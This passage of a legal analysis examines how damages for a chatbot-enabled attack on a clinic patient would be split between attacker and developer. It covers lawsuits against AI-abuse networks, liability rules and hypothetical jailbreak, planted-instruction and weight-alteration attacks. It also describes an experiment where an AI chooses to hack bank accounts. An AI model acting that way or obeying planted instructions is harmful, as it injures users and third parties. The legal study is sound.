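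No appeal court has decided whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers, or whether a developer that detects a dangerous user must warn the police or the person at risk. The shooting cases also raise the question of whether a user's crime ends the developer's responsibility, but a judge could dismiss them without answering it by finding that the developer had no legal duty.

How robust the law requires a model to be is just as uncertain. No jury has heard how often a developer's safeguards failed in testing, compared them with those of its competitors, or weighed the cost of stronger ones. No court has yet decided a case in which a victim like V was hurt through an attack found by search, a planted instruction or altered weights. Microsoft has gone to court over organised attempts to bypass its safeguards, but there the developer was suing the attackers.

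## How should damages be divided between developer and attacker?

In principle, the attacker owes V full compensation. Developers can sue attackers too. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people over the activities of a network that its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls Storm-2139. Members allegedly found customers' login credentials exposed online, used them to get into AI services, and sold access to other people with instructions for making harmful images, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

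### What the attacker owes

Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025) relies on federal laws against computer fraud, racketeering, false trademarks and tools that bypass the protection on copyrighted software. It also alleges trespass and interference with contracts under Virginia law. The copyright statute allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, and Microsoft alleges at least 2,500 acts, so that claim could be worth between $500,000 and $6.25 million. Microsoft also seeks triple damages for racketeering.

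Three of the defendants allegedly got into Microsoft's systems without making any forbidden images. Microsoft could sue them anyway, because its main complaint is that they broke in with stolen credentials.

A jailbreaker who uses their own account is harder to sue for computer fraud. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. The US Supreme Court held that he had not broken the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because he was entitled to use the database. A jailbreaker who rephrases a request is likewise entitled to use the chatbot. Microsoft's copyright theory, which treats evading the content filters as unlawful access to the software behind them, might apply to such a person, but it is largely untested.

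A claim for breach of contract is simpler. Microsoft's customer agreement forbids users from working around technical limitations, and a developer can sue a customer who breaks a term like that. V can't sue under the agreement because V is not a party to it. All these claims would compensate only the developer, for its own losses, such as the cost of investigating.

V's own claim concerns the attack on the clinic. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets some victims sue, and physical injury and interference with medical care are among the harms that can qualify them to do so. But the Act defines "damage" and "loss" mainly in terms of data and computer costs, which fits the clinic's losses better than V's. V would be safer bringing an ordinary tort claim, for battery if the attacker meant to hurt patients or for negligence if the attacker merely ignored the danger to them. The attacker could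 also go to prison. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, an unauthorised act that causes serious injury can carry a life sentence.

### Attackers who can't be found or can't pay

A single patient would have little chance of getting as far in identifying attackers as Microsoft did with Storm-2139. Microsoft has a full-time cybercrime unit, and it still needed a lawsuit and a court order seizing a website to identify some of the people behind the group. In February 2025 it named four, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It knew several of the others only by alias.

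A plaintiff who wins in court may still receive no money. NK News' *Microsoft won a lawsuit against North Korean hackers* (2021) reports that two unidentified defendants never responded and that the court awarded Microsoft no damages. The Storm-2139 entry in Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* describes seized domains and lost criminal revenue but mentions no damages. In a phishing case on the same list, an Egyptian court imposed prison sentences and fines of about $30,000.

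Google's experience looks similar so far. In June 2026 it sued a China-based phishing network that it accuses of using its Gemini models. Swift (2026) reports in *Google brings first US suit over abuse of its AI products* that the network sold its service for as little as $88 a week. According to Law360's *Google Gets Judge To Block 'Outsider Enterprise' Phishing*, a federal judge soon barred the network from using Gemini for its scams. Orders like this may protect future victims, but they don't compensate people who have already been harmed.

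Insurance rarely covers the attacker's share, because liability policies usually exclude harm that the insured person caused on purpose. V's compensation therefore depends heavily on whether the developer must pay that share as well as its own.

### Who covers the missing share?

Suppose V's damages come to $10 million. Of this, $6 million is economic loss, such as medical bills and lost earnings, and $4 million is non-economic loss, such as pain. A jury finds the attacker 80% at fault and the developer 20%, and the attacker has no money.

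Under **several liability**, each defendant pays only its own share. The developer pays $2 million and V goes without the rest.

Under **joint and several liability**, V can collect the full $10 million from either defendant. A defendant that pays more than its share can claim the excess from the others, which is called a right of contribution. If the developer pays the full amount, it has an $8 million claim against the attacker, but that claim is worthless here.

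California splits the damages. Defendants are jointly liable for economic loss but only severally liable for non-economic loss, so V recovers

$6m + (20% × $4m) = $6.8m.

| Rule | Developer pays V | V goes without | Developer's claim against the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $2m | $8m | None |
| Joint and several liability | $10m | Nothing | $8m |
| California's split rule | $6.8m | $3.2m | $4.8m |

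The rule also determines how hard the parties will fight over percentages of fault. Each percentage point that moves from the attacker to the developer adds $100,000 to V's recovery under several liability, $40,000 in California, and nothing under joint and several liability.

When the attacker doesn't pay, someone else has to bear the attacker's share, and V did nothing wrong. Joint liability puts that share on the developer, which can seem harsh because the developer would pay the same $10 million whether the jury found it 1% or 99% at fault. Several liability leaves that share with V and also weakens the developer's incentive to take care. In the earlier worked example, a $5 million classifier prevented $15 million of harm a year, so reasonable care required it. If attackers never pay and the developer owes only 20%, the developer would pay about $3 million a year in damages without the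 classifier, so it would save money by leaving it out.

Some states use a compromise called reallocation, which divides a penniless defendant's share among the parties who can pay, in proportion to their own fault. If the developer is the only defendant with money and V is blameless, the developer still pays everything. Reallocation makes more difference when there are two solvent defendants.

States disagree about whether a jury may assign fault to someone who isn't in court. In states that allow this, the developer has an incentive to blame the absent attacker, which lawyers call the empty chair defence. The victim then has to argue that the attacker's share should be smaller, because the attacker isn't there to do so.

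Product liability can change the result. According to White and Williams' state-by-state guide, *Joint and Several Liability*, California makes every company in a defective product's chain of distribution jointly responsible for the claimant's full damages when the product alone caused the harm. Its courts are divided over how far the split rule otherwise applies to strict liability. In the EU, once V had proved a defect, Article 13 of the new Directive would stop a developer from reducing V's compensation by blaming the attacker.

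### Can a jury compare carelessness with malice?

The 80–20 split assumes that a jury can divide fault between a careless company and a deliberate criminal. Some American courts accept this. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a man attacked a customer in the car park of a bar in California. The jury found the attacker 75% at fault, the bar 20% and the customer 5%, and the appeal court held that the bar owed only its 20% share of the non-economic damages.

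Other courts separate damage caused by carelessness from damage caused intentionally. In *Tegman v. Accident & Medical Investigations* (2003), the Washington Supreme Court held that judges must make this separation and that careless defendants are jointly liable only for the damage carelessness caused. That may work when different acts cause different losses, but V has a single injury, and both the attacker's crime and the developer's carelessness were necessary for all of it.

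Those who favour dividing damages by comparing the developer's fault with the attacker's say that juries already weigh very different kinds of carelessness against each other, and that a company shouldn't pay as if it had committed the crime. Opponents reply that this method shrinks the developer's share as the attack gets worse, because an attacker who wants to kill a clinic's patients deserves a larger share than one who wants to embarrass the clinic. They object that the developer would then owe the smallest share for the attacks that safeguards most need to stop.

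The apportionment volume of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* lets juries compare the two kinds of fault, but section 14 adds a rule for defendants who are liable because they failed to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong. They owe the wrongdoer's share of the damages as well as their own. A hotel that leaves a broken lock on a guest's door, for example, would owe the guest the burglar's share too. In V's case, the developer would owe its own $2 million share and the attacker's $8 million share.

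Much depends on what counts as "specific". V would argue that the developer trained its chatbot to refuse requests for attack code because criminals ask for it, so the risk was specific. The developer would argue that a hotel protects known guests in a building it controls, whereas V is one of millions of strangers whom an attacker might hurt. V's argument is stronger when the developer hosts the model and knew about the technique, and weaker when the only complaint is that the developer released a generally capable model.

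Section 14 is also narrower than full joint liability. A defendant covers the intentional wrongdoer's share but not the share of another careless company.

### The World Trade Center garage

The 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center shows how much of the blame a jury may put on the careless party. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey was sued over the attack, in which terrorists parked a van bomb in the public garage under the towers. In 1985 the Port Authority's own security planners had warned of a car bomb there and recommended ending public parking.

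In 2005 a jury found the Port Authority 68% at fault for the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and the terrorists 32%. The split mattered because in New York a defendant more than 50% at fault can have to pay all of the non-economic damages. An appeal court upheld the finding in *Nash v Port Auth. of N.Y. & N.J* (Lippman, 2008). Sebok (2008), in *A New York Appeals Court Allows Victims ... to Recover Massive Damages*, wrote that the bill could reach $100 million for 55 victims.

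New York's highest court reversed that decision by four votes to three in *Matter of World Trade Ctr. Bombing Litig* (Jones, 2011). The majority held that the Port Authority was immune because providing security was a governmental function. Most of the roughly 200 claims had settled by then, NBC New York reported. One victim, Antonio Ruiz, lost an award of about $824,000 because of the reversal, according to a later ruling published by the New York State courts.

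A private developer has no such immunity, so the reason for the reversal wouldn't help it. Mausler, a lawyer who summarised the decision, notes that the dissenting judges thought the evidence permitted the jury's split. The verdict is weak authority because it was reversed, but it shows that a jury can blame a careless defendant more than the murderers it failed to stop. V's lawyers would look for a document like the 1985 warning, such as an internal report that rated a jailbreak as severe and recommended a fix.

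### How people divide blame between a user, an AI and its developer

Jurors may bring intuitions about AI into the courtroom. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments that tested such intuitions in British and American participants. In four, participants read a short story in which a widely used AI system hacks hundreds of bank accounts. In the other, a man does the hacking after an AI instructs him to make money. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the loss, how much it was to blame and how able it was to foresee the loss. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without each party.

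In one version, a malicious user tells the AI to get money by breaking into the bank. In another, an innocent user asks it only to "generate money quickly", and the AI chooses to hack the bank. About 55 people read each version. The researchers later recruited about 80 new people for each of two versions that also mentioned the developer. In the one with the malicious user, the developer knew from its tests that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the one with the innocent user, the developer had failed to test it properly.

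| Average blame, out of 100 | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user, developer not mentioned | 87 | 47 | – |
| Malicious user, careless developer | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| Innocent user, developer not mentioned | 50 | 74 | – |
| Innocent user, careless developer | 36 | 68 | 82 |

Mentioning the developer cut the innocent user's blame from 49.7 to 36.4 but left the malicious user's at around 87. The innocent user's blame fell even though the later story also made him look worse, saying he had left the AI unsupervised while he went shopping. Blame for the AI did not change significantly in either case.

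These results suggest that a developer's carelessness does little to reduce the attacker's blame. They also suggest that the attacker's guilt doesn't clear the developer. When the user was malicious, participants still gave the developer a blame score of 78, and they rated the developer higher than the user for foreseeability, at 81 against 71.

Turning the scores into shares of damages would be a mistake. Participants rated each party separately, so the scores did not have to add up to 100 the way a jury's percentages do. If we compare only the malicious user's 87.5 with the developer's 77.8, the developer's share is 47%. If the developer must also answer for the AI's 49.2, because nobody can sue the AI, its share rises to 59%. We cannot tell from the experiment which calculation a jury would make, or whether it would make either.

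The stories also lack a jailbreak. The malicious user asks and the AI obeys, so the results can't show whether people would blame a developer less if its safeguards had resisted for weeks. Carro and Lagnado also didn't include a careful developer, so it is unclear whether participants were reacting to the developer's carelessness or would blame any company whose AI robs a bank. Participants answered alone, about one invented crime, without hearing evidence or a judge's instructions.

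### What should set the developer's share?

Under the apportionment Restatement, juries should consider each party's conduct, including its intent and the risks it knew about, and how strongly that conduct is connected to the harm. Four more specific factors might help in jailbreak cases.

The effort an attack took is one sign of whether a cause is internal or external. The developer should seemingly pay less when the attack was hard, but effort can also count against the developer, because a long search on its own service gives it more chances to notice the attacker. A jury should also consider the effort this attacker made, rather than the effort of whoever first found the technique.

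**Uplift** is a better test of whether the developer should pay at all than of how much it should pay, because without uplift V's claim against the developer probably fails on causation. Even if the model was essential to the attack, that is weak evidence that the developer was careless, because an excellent model with strong safeguards could give more uplift than a mediocre one with none.

Prior notice deserves a lot of weight, because a developer that knows about a working jailbreak and leaves it open has chosen to run the risk. Notice is also relatively easy to prove from bug reports and internal messages. But considering only what a developer knew could punish developers for inviting reports and let a company lower its share of damages by not looking for jailbreaks, so a jury should also count what a reasonable developer would have discovered.

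**Ability to prevent** the harm makes the developer's share depend on the precaution it left out. The classifier in the earlier worked example would have stopped three in four of the attacks that succeeded without it. A jury could reasonably assign the developer a larger share for omitting that classifier than for omitting one that would have stopped one attack in twenty. The factor also helps compare companies, since one may have been able to prevent the harm much more cheaply than another.

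Prior notice and the ability to prevent the harm should therefore count most, and the effort the attack took is evidence about both. Mukherjee and Chang propose graphing how developers, deployers, users and AI systems contributed to a harm. This could help a jury see who could have prevented what, though the jury would still have to choose each party's percentage of the damages.

The same facts will already have helped show that the developer was careless. A jury shouldn't count them again as separate wrongs, but it needs them to judge how serious the carelessness was.

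### Shares in the four test cases

The percentages below only illustrate how the factors might work. They are for cases where V has proved the developer careless, damages are again $10 million, and only the attacker is unable to pay.

| Case | Attacker | Developer | Software firm | V recovers under several liability | V recovers in California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased request | 60% | 40% | – | $4m | $7.6m |
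| Searched-for attack | 85% | 15% | – | $1.5m | $6.6m |
| Planted instruction | 55% | 10% | 35% | $4.5m | $7.8m |
| Altered weights | 90% | 10% | – | $1m | $6.4m |

The developer's share is largest for the rephrased request, because the developer had months of notice and could have blocked the technique cheaply. A jury that reasoned like the one in the World Trade Center case might assign it well over 40%. Section 14 also applies most easily here, since the developer failed to stop the kind of request it had trained the chatbot to refuse.

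In the case where the attacker searched for a jailbreak, the developer should pay nothing if reasonable monitoring would have missed the attacker. The 15% share applies only if the developer overlooked weeks of suspicious traffic. Even with that share, a court that applied section 14 would make the developer liable for $10 million, which seems severe for one failure by a company that had blocked every known jailbreak. California's result isn't much milder, because most of V's loss is economic.

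In the planted-instruction case, the software firm deserves a larger share than the developer because it let the agent use patient records while reading strangers' web pages. Limiting that access would probably have been cheaper and more reliable than anything the developer could have done to the model. If section 14 applies to both companies, the firm is liable for up to $9 million (its own 35% plus the attacker's 55%) and the developer for up to $6.5 million, though V can't collect more than $10 million in total. If the firm goes bankrupt, V recovers only $6.5 million.

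Reallocation would divide the attacker's $5.5 million between the firm and the developer in the ratio 35 to 10. The firm would then pay about $7.8 million in total and the developer about $2.2 million. This seems the fairest result as long as both can pay, since V is fully compensated and the company with the cheaper precaution pays more.

The administrator who asked the agent to compare prices should bear no share, and neither should the clinic, which took ordinary care. Juries might disagree. The innocent user in Carro and Lagnado's story still scored 36 for blame, although leaving the AI alone may explain part of that. A judge can prevent this mistake by telling the jury that it may assign fault only to people the evidence shows were careless. The answer would change if the agent had asked the administrator to approve an unexplained change to patients' records and the administrator had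 clicked "yes" without reading it.

For the altered weights, the 10% assumes that the developer was careless in publishing the original weights, for example because it never tested what retraining could do. The developer could not prevent the harm after publication, so a jury can consider only what it knew and did before then. Section 14 is hardest to apply here. V could argue that the developer knew strangers would remove the refusals and that some of them would be criminals. But the developer had no continuing control over the copy or its user, and a court might decide that it had created a general danger, not failed to protect V from a specific one. V would then recover only $1 million in a state with several liability.
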